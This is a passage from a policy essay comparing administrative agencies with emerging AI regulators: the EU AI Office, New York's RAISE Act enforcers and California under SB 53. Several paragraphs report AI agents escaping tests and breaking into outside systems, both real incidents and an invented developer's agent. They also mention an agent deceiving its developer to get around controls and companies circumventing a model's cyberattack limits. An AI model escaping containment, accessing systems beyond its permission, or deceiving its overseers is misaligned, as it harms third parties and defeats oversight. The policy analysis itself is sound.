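Whether this counts as ossification depends on how long a rule ought to take. McGarity contrasted the one to two years that the FTC needed in the 1960s with the five years that a rule might take by the 1990s. Only 17 of the Interior rules took five years or longer. The extra time also brought fuller explanations. The average National Park Service proposal grew from 1,161 words to 3,206, and the average final rule from 849 to 4,014. In 1959 the Park Service could answer the public by saying only that it had considered all relevant matters.

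The Interior figures fit the strong form of the thesis badly, but they give every rule equal weight. Much of the growth came from the Fish and Wildlife Service, which had to issue rules on individual species after Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973. After 1973 the agency finished nearly all its other rules within a year, but fewer than 60 per cent of its endangered species rules, which raised harder scientific and political questions. Delay may therefore be concentrated in the rules people care about most.

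This test also measures time only from the date an agency publishes a proposal. At OSHA, an average of 54 of the 93 months had passed by then. An agency that spends years preparing for a lawsuit before it proposes a rule would look fairly quick, and one deterred from proposing any rule wouldn't appear at all. Yackee and Yackee acknowledge both gaps.

The law professor Richard Pierce thought they had used the wrong measure of delay. In the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, he proposes judging it by the views of people who know each agency's work, and finds that a "veritable army" of them consider delay a serious problem. These people know what a late rule would have done, which a count of days can't show. But they are likely to remember the worst cases.

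Pierce had earlier argued that an agency would seldom start a rule that needed five to ten years of work and had only a 50 per cent chance of surviving in court. William Jordan's research makes the odds look better. He followed 61 rules that the main appeals court for federal agencies sent back between 1985 and 1995, and in all but five the agency eventually saved at least part of what it wanted. If courts send back half of all challenged rules and 5 in 61 of those fail for good, the chance of losing everything is about 4 per cent, though an agency whose rule is sent back still has to do some of the work twice.

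Two other studies cast doubt on parts of McGarity's argument. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) reports that a study of 150 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules found hardly any link between White House review and the time a rule took. Connor Raso compared binding rules with informal guidance at five agencies, including OSHA. On average, there were only 8 significant guidance documents for every 100 rules, so informal guidance had not replaced rulemaking.

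The most recent test covers state agencies, which face many of the same constraints as federal ones. Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 agency leaders across all 50 states and concluded that their agencies still issue numerous rules. A survey can cover agencies whose records nobody has compiled, but its results depend on what leaders remember and are willing to admit.

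### What *Loper Bright* changed

From 1984 to 2024, a federal court that found a statute unclear had to accept any reasonable reading of it by the agency in charge. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still consider the agency's reading, and they must respect any discretion that Congress has given it.

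The Federal Communications Commission's net neutrality rules, which forbade internet providers to block or slow particular traffic, show what agencies have lost. The rules depended on whether broadband was a "telecommunications service". Under the old approach, one appeals court upheld both the Commission's 2015 decision that it was and its decision a few years later that it wasn't. The Commission then reversed itself again, but in January 2025 another appeals court relied on *Loper Bright* to rule that broadband wasn't a telecommunications service. A new majority on the Commission can't reverse that ruling by itself, though it could have reversed the Commission's own earlier decision.

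The new approach would probably not have changed the outcome of the vehicle and workplace cases. NHTSA lost the *Chrysler* case twelve years before *Chevron* deference began, and OSHA lost its 428 limits while that deference was in force, mainly for lack of evidence. The new approach changes what an agency can do after losing. NHTSA could repair its rule by describing a better test dummy, and most of the agencies in Jordan's sample recovered in a similar way. But an agency can't repair a rule by explaining it better once a court has decided that the statute doesn't allow it.

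*Loper Bright* doesn't give agencies a clear reason to prefer cases to rules, because judges now interpret the statute for themselves in both. The day before that decision, the Court made some casework harder by holding in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its own judges to impose fines for fraud. Counting the rules issued since 2024 won't by itself show the effect of either decision, because in early 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they proposed a new one, which would have reduced the number anyway.

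### A regulator that decides one drug at a time

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides applications for new drugs one by one, and it has kept far more discretion than NHTSA or OSHA. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, explained in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA kept this discretion because no company may sell a new drug until the agency approves it, and because companies, doctors and politicians have usually trusted its judgment.

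The FDA acquired this veto in two steps, each after a disaster. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans. The next year Congress required companies to apply before they sold a new drug, although an application took effect after 60 days if the FDA did not object. In 1960 an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for the sedative thalidomide. She repeatedly called the evidence incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. The drug was still not on sale in the United States when doctors in Europe linked it to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA approved it, and required proof that the drug worked in addition to evidence that it was safe.

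When a regulator can veto a product, delay costs the company money. If a new drug would bring in $1 million a day and the FDA asks for another six-month trial, the company loses about $180 million in sales while it runs the trial. A lawsuit could easily take longer, and the drug would stay off the market in the meantime. If NHTSA writes a rule that would cost a carmaker $50 on each of the 4 million cars it sells in a year, the carmaker saves $200 million for every year it holds up the rule in court. Delay therefore gives companies a reason to comply with the FDA but to sue NHTSA. Proposals to license AI models would put the AI regulator in the FDA's position.

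Drug companies also have to keep returning to the same regulator. Insurers before an accident board gain from being repeat players, but a drug company that sues the FDA over one product will soon need the same officials to approve another. Carpenter calls this gatekeeping power, and it works mostly without formal orders because companies try to anticipate what reviewers will want. He distinguishes it from the power to give orders and the power to define the terms others use. The FDA exercised the power to define terms in 1963, when it divided human trials into the three phases that researchers around the world still use to describe their trials.

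The FDA's officials can influence the evidence on a drug years before they judge it, because a company needs the agency's permission to test the drug on people. An accident board can't do this, because a worker's claim reaches it after the injury. A simple count of who starts each case would still make the FDA's reviewers look passive, since they wait for companies to file.

Rules strengthened the FDA's casework. In 1970 the agency defined what counted as an "adequate and well-controlled" trial. Three years later the Supreme Court accepted that the agency could refuse a hearing to a company whose evidence plainly fell short of that definition. As with the disability grid, officials settled a general question once instead of arguing it in every case. They still had considerable discretion in judging whether a particular drug's benefits outweighed its risks.

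The FDA's strength comes from both its veto and its reputation, and their effects are hard to separate because each supports the other. Kelsey became a national heroine because she had a veto to use, and her fame then helped the agency win a stronger one. One way to separate the effects is to look at products that the FDA cannot veto, or for which it has already used its veto.

The FDA had much less power once a drug was on sale. In 2000 a large trial suggested that the painkiller Vioxx caused more heart attacks than an older drug. The FDA could not simply order a new warning, so it negotiated with the manufacturer, Merck, and the label did not change until 2002. Merck kept earning money from Vioxx throughout the talks. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order such changes.

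Dietary supplements need no approval, and the FDA must prove that one is dangerous before removing it from the market. It proposed limits on the stimulant ephedra in 1997 but did not ban it from supplements until 2004, after many reports of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA had the same name and much the same reputation in all these cases, so the veto itself seems to matter a good deal.

The veto also has drawbacks. People who die waiting for a good drug are harder to identify than the victims of a harmful drug the FDA approved, so officials have reason to be too cautious. In the late 1980s AIDS activists drew attention to the people waiting by protesting outside the FDA's headquarters, and the agency created faster routes to approval.

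A heavy caseload could have overwhelmed even the FDA. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies for reviewing their applications, in return for committing to target dates for the reviews. The fees pay for more reviewers, so a rise in applications need not take staff away from other work, which is what happened in the model of an agency with 50 staff. The fees also make the FDA depend on the industry it regulates for part of its budget.

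## What are today's AI regulators empowered to decide?

In Europe and the United States, a company can release a new general-purpose AI model without a regulator's approval, whereas a drug company has to wait for the FDA's. General-purpose models can do many kinds of work, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can still keep a model off the market in an urgent case, test models, and fine their developers. American states have mostly required developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

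These powers are all recent. California's main law took effect in January 2026, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed on 2 August. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

### The European AI Office

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces the EU's 2024 AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act assigns some powers to the Office and others to the Commission, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89* reproduces a definition under which any reference to the Office counts as a reference to the Commission. A fine is therefore formally a decision of the Commission, whose members are politicians nominated by the EU's governments.

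Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) sets out what companies must do. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, explain its limits to companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattack. These extra duties apply even if the model is released under an open licence. The Commission can issue guidance and adjust some technical details, such as the criteria for systemic risk, but adding a duty requires new legislation.

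The EU AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the Office's two enforcement units. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 more enforcement posts for 2027, if the budget allows. These would bring the enforcement staff to about 111, while the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Recruitment is an obstacle as well as money, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes trouble filling posts.

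Companies that build products on another company's model can complain to the Office about the model's provider. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened two days before the enforcement powers began. An official panel of 60 independent scientists can also alert the Office to a systemic risk. Members of the public can use a separate form, the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, to complain about AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. The form does not cover the duties of model providers, so someone could not use it to complain that a provider tested its model badly.

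### One incident, from first question to fine

Suppose a company called Larkfield is testing an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks by itself. The agent escapes from the test and breaks into a parcel company's computers. Larkfield reports this to the AI Office.

Officials first decide whether to pursue the report, then whether to talk to Larkfield informally or send it a formal request. They will usually talk first. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls informal dialogues a "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

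Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission formally request Larkfield's documents and any other information it needs to judge whether Larkfield has complied. The Commission chooses the questions and the deadline. Larkfield has to answer, and the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer even if it did everything else right.

After reading a developer's answers, European Commission officials can drop the matter, ask more questions or test the model. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows a test if the answers are insufficient or if officials are investigating a systemic risk. They must first consult a board of national representatives. If they go ahead, they decide whether to use outside experts and how much access to the model to demand.

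The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets detailed rules for these tests and for fines. Testers' access can extend to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and to everything Larkfield's own employees can see. Officials can make Larkfield switch off any logs that would show what the testers did. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider whether that person has had contracts with Larkfield or another provider in at least the previous twelve months. Larkfield can object to the expert, and the Commission decides whether to uphold the objection.

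If the test shows that the agent could easily escape again, *Article 93* allows the European Commission to request better safeguards, or to ask Larkfield to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a company that ignores these requests. If Larkfield instead offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the company's promises binding and end the matter without deciding whether Larkfield broke the law.

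In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures before the rest of the procedure is finished, including keeping a model off the market. Officials must first find, on an initial look, that Larkfield has broken the Act and that there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. This power is the closest the Commission has to the FDA's veto, but the Commission has to act first and give reasons, while the FDA can wait for a company to prove its drug is safe.

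Before fining Larkfield, the Commission would have to send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The reply couldn't exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes. Larkfield would receive the documents the findings mention, and its outside lawyers and technical experts could normally see the rest of the evidence in confidence.

The Commission can then close the case or decide that Larkfield broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps the fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage matters only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. If Larkfield's turnover is €4 billion, the cap is

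0.03 × €4 billion = €120 million.

Within that limit, the Commission sets the amount according to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. It could also decide not to fine Larkfield. If Larkfield appeals, the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has plenty of time to make these choices. It can fine Larkfield until five years after the conduct ends, and each request for information restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years. It can also reopen a closed case, for example if Larkfield supplied misleading information.

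The Commission has to hear Larkfield before fining it. But this procedure doesn't require the Commission to take the next step against a company, the way an accident board has to decide the claims that workers bring. The Commission can set priorities, much as Landis wanted regulators to do, and it can also drop a serious case without ruling on it.

### The first requests

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler was probably in a better position to know because he is a lawyer whose firm represents providers.

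The Office called each document a "Simple request for information". That title could mislead a company into thinking a reply is optional, because companies don't have to answer simple requests about finished AI systems. Article 91, which covers models, contains no such exception.

According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security, outside testing and monitoring of models after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the Office. But cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* gives more than 30 as the total for all the requests, so it isn't clear how many companies had to answer questions about safety.

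In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received information requests. During the summer, OpenAI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three outside organizations. According to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the Office had found that the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

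According to the same report, legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The agents caused the damage during testing, before anyone had bought or used them, so it matters whether a provider's duties begin before release. Virkkunen says that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If the Commission fined a company on that basis, the Court of Justice could settle the question, and its answer would bind the Commission in later cases. If a company instead fixed the problem after a private dialogue, the question would stay open.

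On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, including how many incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Officials were still analysing the replies to the earlier requests. She said the first actions are always requests for information, and that investigations could follow.

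As of early December, the Commission appears to have opened no formal proceedings over a general-purpose model and imposed no fines. A request for information doesn't mean a company has broken the rules. Four months is too short to tell whether the Commission is reluctant to fine companies, since it could hardly have finished a contested case in that time.

An EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent began to apply on 2 December. The ban is separate from the rules on models, and the Office shares its enforcement with national authorities. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), individuals can complain to these national authorities or go to court. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, more than double the percentage for model providers. The Office could receive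 many more complaints from individuals than from companies that build on a model.

### A voluntary code with practical force

The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but leaves much of the method open. In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice to fill in the detail. Independent experts had drafted it after consulting companies and other groups. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

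A company can legally refuse to sign the code, but it then has to show that it meets its legal duties in some other way. Suppose Larkfield has signed and a competitor has not. When officials discuss testing with the companies, they can ask Larkfield whether it did what the safety chapter describes, but the competitor has to explain its own method and convince them that it works equally well. Even a company with a good alternative may find it cheaper to follow the code.

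The Office can monitor whether signatories keep their promises under the code, and the Commission must take those promises into account when it sets a fine. But Article 101 doesn't list breaking the code among the reasons for a fine. If Larkfield skipped a test that the code calls for, the Commission would have to show that Larkfield had broken the Act itself. The missing test might be good evidence, because Larkfield had accepted the test as a way of meeting its duties.

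The code therefore functions partly as a rule, but officials can still accept another method. It resembles the internal instructions of Britain's Supplementary Benefits Commission, which guided officers but did not bind the tribunals. Those instructions were secret, however, whereas companies can read the code before they decide how to test a model.

### New York's two enforcers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act divides enforcement between two bodies. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's financial regulator, receives reports and can write rules. The attorney general can sue developers for the larger penalties, so a judge decides whether they have to pay.

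Most of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) applies only to large frontier developers, defined as those that have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, and have used or plan to use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. The act requires each of them to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

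Each developer writes its own framework. The Act lists the subjects it must cover, such as outside assessments and protecting the model's weights, but doesn't set how safe a model must be. If a developer promises ten tests and runs nine, the attorney general can sue it for not following its framework. A developer that promised only five tests would be less likely to be sued. A developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days.

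LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) describes a separate bill that would give the state more say by having DIGIT set minimum standards for the frameworks. The bill was in a Senate committee in May 2026.

DIGIT already has the power to require additional reports, and it may need this power because the Act defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Unauthorized access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Larkfield's agent hurt nobody when it broke into the parcel company. Larkfield might still have to report the break-in if the agent had deceived Larkfield to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Otherwise, Larkfield might not report it unless DIGIT had written a broader rule.

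A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of deciding that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. The public can also report incidents. DIGIT must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's, so it can't become entirely a complaints office unless it chooses to. From 2028, it must also publish an annual report, which can recommend changes to the law.

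Large developers must register with DIGIT and together pay for running the scheme. DIGIT made its first full-time hire in September 2026, with more to follow, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). It has since opened its registration portal. In November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

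DIGIT can impose only small penalties itself. After a hearing, it can charge $1,000 a day for failing to register or to correct false information, plus any unpaid contribution to DIGIT's costs. A developer that ignored the registration rule for a year would owe $365,000 in daily penalties. The Act forbids a large developer to operate in the state without registering, but it doesn't require DIGIT to approve the model first.

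### California and Illinois

New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports and share a definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 did not create a separate AI regulator, though. Developers report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and fires, and the attorney general can sue them for up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers.

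California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, five times as long as New York does. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that Illinois's SB 315 has similar requirements to California's but also requires independent audits of developers. Before anything goes wrong, an auditor can check whether a developer has kept its promises, which a state official who only reads incident reports can't do. But auditors don't have a regulator's powers, so somebody else would have to act on their findings.

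California legislators have also debated using private organizations to check AI models. Under the 2025 version of SB 813, the attorney general would have approved organizations to certify models as safe, and developers of certified models would have gained some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. These versions covered who may check a model, but would not have created an official with the power to withdraw a model.

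### Testing without the power to order

The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, but it has no power to fine a developer or stop a release. It needs a company's cooperation to examine a model before its public release. Its results may persuade the company to delay the release.

New York's new research centre at Binghamton University is in a similar position. It has $55 million in donations and capital, and will evaluate AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. But the RAISE Act doesn't let the state demand access to a model for testing. Unless the developer agrees to give more access, the centre may have to test the version that customers get, whereas the Commission can demand a version that only employees have used.

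President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement in which the companies agreed to use internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is not a regulator, and no official can enforce it in court.

### The regulators compared

| | European Commission's AI Office | New York's DIGIT and attorney general | California's agencies under SB 53 |
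|---|---|---|---|
| Make rules | Procedure, guidance and some technical details | Yes, including new reporting duties | Very limited |
| Investigate on its own initiative | Yes | DIGIT can review reports, and the attorney general can investigate | Attorney general can investigate |
| Demand documents | Yes, including information specific to one case | Reports and filings under the Act or DIGIT's rules | Reports under the Act |
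| Test models | Yes | No power in the Act | No power in the Act |
| Block a release | Yes, and quickly in an urgent case | No express power | No express power |
| Fine developers | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, through a court; DIGIT can charge $1,000 a day over registration | Up to $1 million per violation, through a court |
| Who can bring matters to it | Developers, companies that build on a model, the scientific panel and whistleblowers | Developers and the public | Developers, the public and whistleblowers |
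| Developers covered | All providers of general-purpose models; requests went to more than 30 companies | Mostly those with revenue above $500 million and a very large model | Mostly the same group as New York |
| Staff | 71 in two enforcement units | DIGIT made its first full-time hire in September 2026; the attorney general has a separate unit | No separate AI office |
| Appeals | Court of Justice | State courts | State courts |

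DIGIT has to publish a list of the large developers that register in New York, so it should soon be clear how many there are. The list will probably be short, and nearly every company on it will be a repeat player.

The Commission combines nearly all the powers that Landis wanted an agency to have. It can notice a problem, investigate it, order a remedy and impose a fine, and a court gets involved only if the company objects. In New York, DIGIT would need the attorney general and a judge to punish a developer for ignoring an incident report. But DIGIT has more discretion over rules, because it can write a new reporting duty without returning to the legislature and the Commission can't.

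The penalties differ even more. A developer with annual revenue of 4 billion, in euros or dollars, risks a fine of up to 120 million in Europe and up to 1 million, or 0.025 per cent of its revenue, for a first violation in New York. It might gain more than that by releasing a model a day early, so New York's law probably depends more on publicity and the developer's reputation than on the fine.

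## Would an AI safety regulator follow the same path?

An AI regulator would start with very little of the claims work that occupied California's accident commission. In one thirteen-month period early on, that commission received about 870 compensation claims. The European Commission sent its first information requests to just over 30 AI companies, none of which had asked it to decide anything.

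### What would keep claims away

Many proposals deliberately cover only a few companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large developers, not particular models or uses. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also covers only a handful of them. Officials who deal with ten companies can learn how each one works. That knowledge doesn't protect them from capture, since the Interstate Commerce Commission knew its railroads very well and was still captured.

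AI regulators also don't compensate injured people. If an escaped agent from Larkfield, the invented developer, damages a parcel company's computers, the parcel company has to sue. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills that would make developers and operators liable for hacking by their agents. Both would send victims to court without involving the regulator.

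The main exception is Europe's ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent, which could bring in many complaints from individuals. But the Commission didn't wait for complaints and, according to The Brussels Times, used a different law on the day the ban began to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps.

AI development is also fast enough to make settled answers go out of date, so a regulator is less likely to fall into routine. California's SB 53 was about six months old when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law didn't apply. A federal bill introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach may have the same gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only incidents outside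 structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began inside a test of an unreleased model.

When a question reopens, an agency gains discretion only if it has the authority to answer it. New York's DIGIT can create a new reporting duty itself. In California, the statute sets the definition, so the governor had to ask two agencies to recommend changes, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported in September. The legislature still has to act on their recommendations.

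### What would push towards routine

The companies are repeat players with a great deal of money. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites *One in four federal lobbyists now work on AI*, a report by the campaign group Public Citizen. Each of the three leading developers has published its own plan for a federal law, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. That could reflect lobbying, or lawmakers may have copied the only people with practical experience.

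Experts also move between regulators and AI companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) advises California on how to carry out SB 53. Since working on that report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who wrote the study of Landis, has moved to Anthropic, Dean Ball to OpenAI, and Michael Chen to the California office that receives incident reports. These moves show how small the pool of experts is, but not that anyone favoured a future employer.

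A developer, like an insurer, can also choose which cases to take to court to set a precedent. Suppose two companies want a ruling that a developer's duties begin only when it releases a model. Larkfield's agent has just done serious damage during a test, so Larkfield promises better safeguards and the case closes without a ruling. Its competitor, which has only filed one test report late, goes to court, and the judges first consider the question in a case where nobody was harmed.

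The best available evidence on how the fear of litigation affects the European Commission comes from its enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports that since enforcement began in April 2023, the Commission has opened more than a dozen proceedings and reached 20 preliminary findings of a breach, but has fined only AliExpress (€550 million), Temu (€200 million) and X (€120 million). Critics call this too hesitant. The Commission answers that its decisions have to survive in court, and that it wants better services more than it wants fines. It recently closed one case against Facebook and Instagram after their owner, Meta, made concessions.

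The Commission still chose these targets, so the prospect of appeals seems to have slowed it without making it passive. Concessions also leave few precedents, with the drawback that other companies learn less about what the law requires.

An AI safety regulator could spend more time on filings than on disputes. Large developers must send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state also receives incident reports. Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years.

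A rough calculation shows when the paperwork becomes a problem. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives the size of the European unit that evaluates models. At 1,600 hours each, 36 people have 57,600 hours a year. The other figures here are invented:

| Work | Hours a year | Share of all hours |
|---|---|---|
| 48 quarterly summaries from 12 developers, at 40 hours each | 1,920 | 3% |
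| 300 incident reports, at 20 hours each | 6,000 | 10% |
| One report from each of 3,000 companies that use AI, at 15 hours each | 45,000 | 78% |

With only the developers to supervise, the unit keeps about 86 per cent of its time for testing and other work it starts itself. If the law also covers the 3,000 companies, the unit keeps 8 per cent. If the number of incidents doubled every year for three years, handling the reports would take 48,000 hours instead of 6,000, even if the law never covered another company.

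AI might make it cheaper for an agency to read company filings. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that AI could let courts, Congress and the public examine large agency records at much lower cost. But companies can use the same tools to write longer filings. Reports may also leave out what matters most. According to ECO, Commissioner Virkkunen told journalists that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

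An agency that can't hire engineers will find it easier to check documents than to test models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for private auditors partly for this reason, since they can pay higher salaries and expand faster than a government office.

Finally, companies want to know in advance what will satisfy the regulator. The Oxford Martin School's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* treats predictable rules as good for both safety and growth. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends that regulators start with broad principles, such as a duty to keep risks at an acceptable level, and have considerable discretion in applying them. More specific rules would come later, as people learn what works. On this plan the agency would deliberately narrow its own discretion, as the Securities and Exchange Commission did with its rule on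 excessive trading, but it needn't become passive.

### Putting numbers on it

In the model of precedent described earlier, the long-run share of cases that no precedent settles is *u* = *v* / (*v* + *pn*), where *n* is the number of decisions a year, *p* is the share of open questions that each decision closes, and *v* is the rate at which change reopens settled questions.

Assume that an AI regulator makes 20 decisions a year, that each closes 2 per cent of the open questions, and that *v* is 0.5, so an answer lasts two years on average. Then

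*u* = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.02 × 20) = 0.5 / 0.9, or about 56 per cent.

The compensation agency's figure was about 2 per cent. Nobody has measured any of these values for AI, so it is worth changing them:

| Assumed regulator | *n* | *p* | *v* | Cases still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation agency | 400 | 0.5% | 0.05 | 2% |
| AI regulator for a few developers | 20 | 2% | 0.5 | 56% |
| The same, if answers last five years | 20 | 2% | 0.2 | 33% |
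| The same, if AI changes as slowly as work injuries | 20 | 2% | 0.05 | 11% |
| The same, if 15 of the 20 matters end in private talks | 5 | 2% | 0.5 | 83% |
| The law also covers thousands of companies that use AI | 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 9% |
| It also pays people whom AI has harmed | 5,000 | 0.2% | 0.5 | 5% |

The last two rows have a lower *p* because a wider law raises more questions, so one decision settles a smaller share of them.

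The first two agencies make nearly the same number of hard decisions. Each year the compensation agency makes about 10 that no precedent settles (2.4 per cent of 400), and the AI regulator makes about 11 (56 per cent of 20). But the compensation agency also has about 390 routine decisions to make, so the AI regulator could give each hard one far more attention.

The row for thousands of companies is somewhat misleading because it pools all the questions. Officials would learn very little from a thousand decisions about hiring software about whether a model's escape during testing breaks the law. If we model the two subjects separately, questions about frontier developers remain 56 per cent open, while the others fall to 9 per cent. The agency would keep its discretion over the most dangerous models but might have no time to use it.

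People disagree about whether a law should reach that far. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) want independent checks on companies that adopt AI as well as those that build it, because the harm depends on the use. A model might need a check when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. They would also tie each finding to one version of a system in one setting, so an update could require a new review. This is a sensible way to find everyday harms, but it would create many reviews for somebody to process.

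### The case against broad discretion

Keeping more than half of the questions open also makes the answers unpredictable for companies. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects to what officials can do with that uncertainty, and its main example is the treatment of two Anthropic models in June 2026.

Anthropic said it had limited the cyberattack abilities of its new model Fable 5. Amazon and five other companies found a way around the limits, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The Commerce Department responded with export controls on Fable 5 and the more advanced Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the order barred foreign nationals from accessing the models, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic found the order too complicated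 to apply person by person, so it shut the models down for everyone. The department lifted the controls at the end of June after private talks.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that legal commentators noted the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to a running model. The Cato Institute argues that the government gave the companies no public standard to meet, no published reasons and no way to appeal. It considers this worse in some ways than an FDA for AI, which it also opposes, because the FDA at least must decide on technical grounds under a statute. It fears that officials with such power will favour the companies they like and punish the others.

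*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the opposite problem in the same administration. In May the White House called off the signing of an order on voluntary model reviews about three hours before the ceremony, after a former adviser phoned the president. The draft had expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein expect a government without a settled process to overreact when an AI-enabled attack comes.

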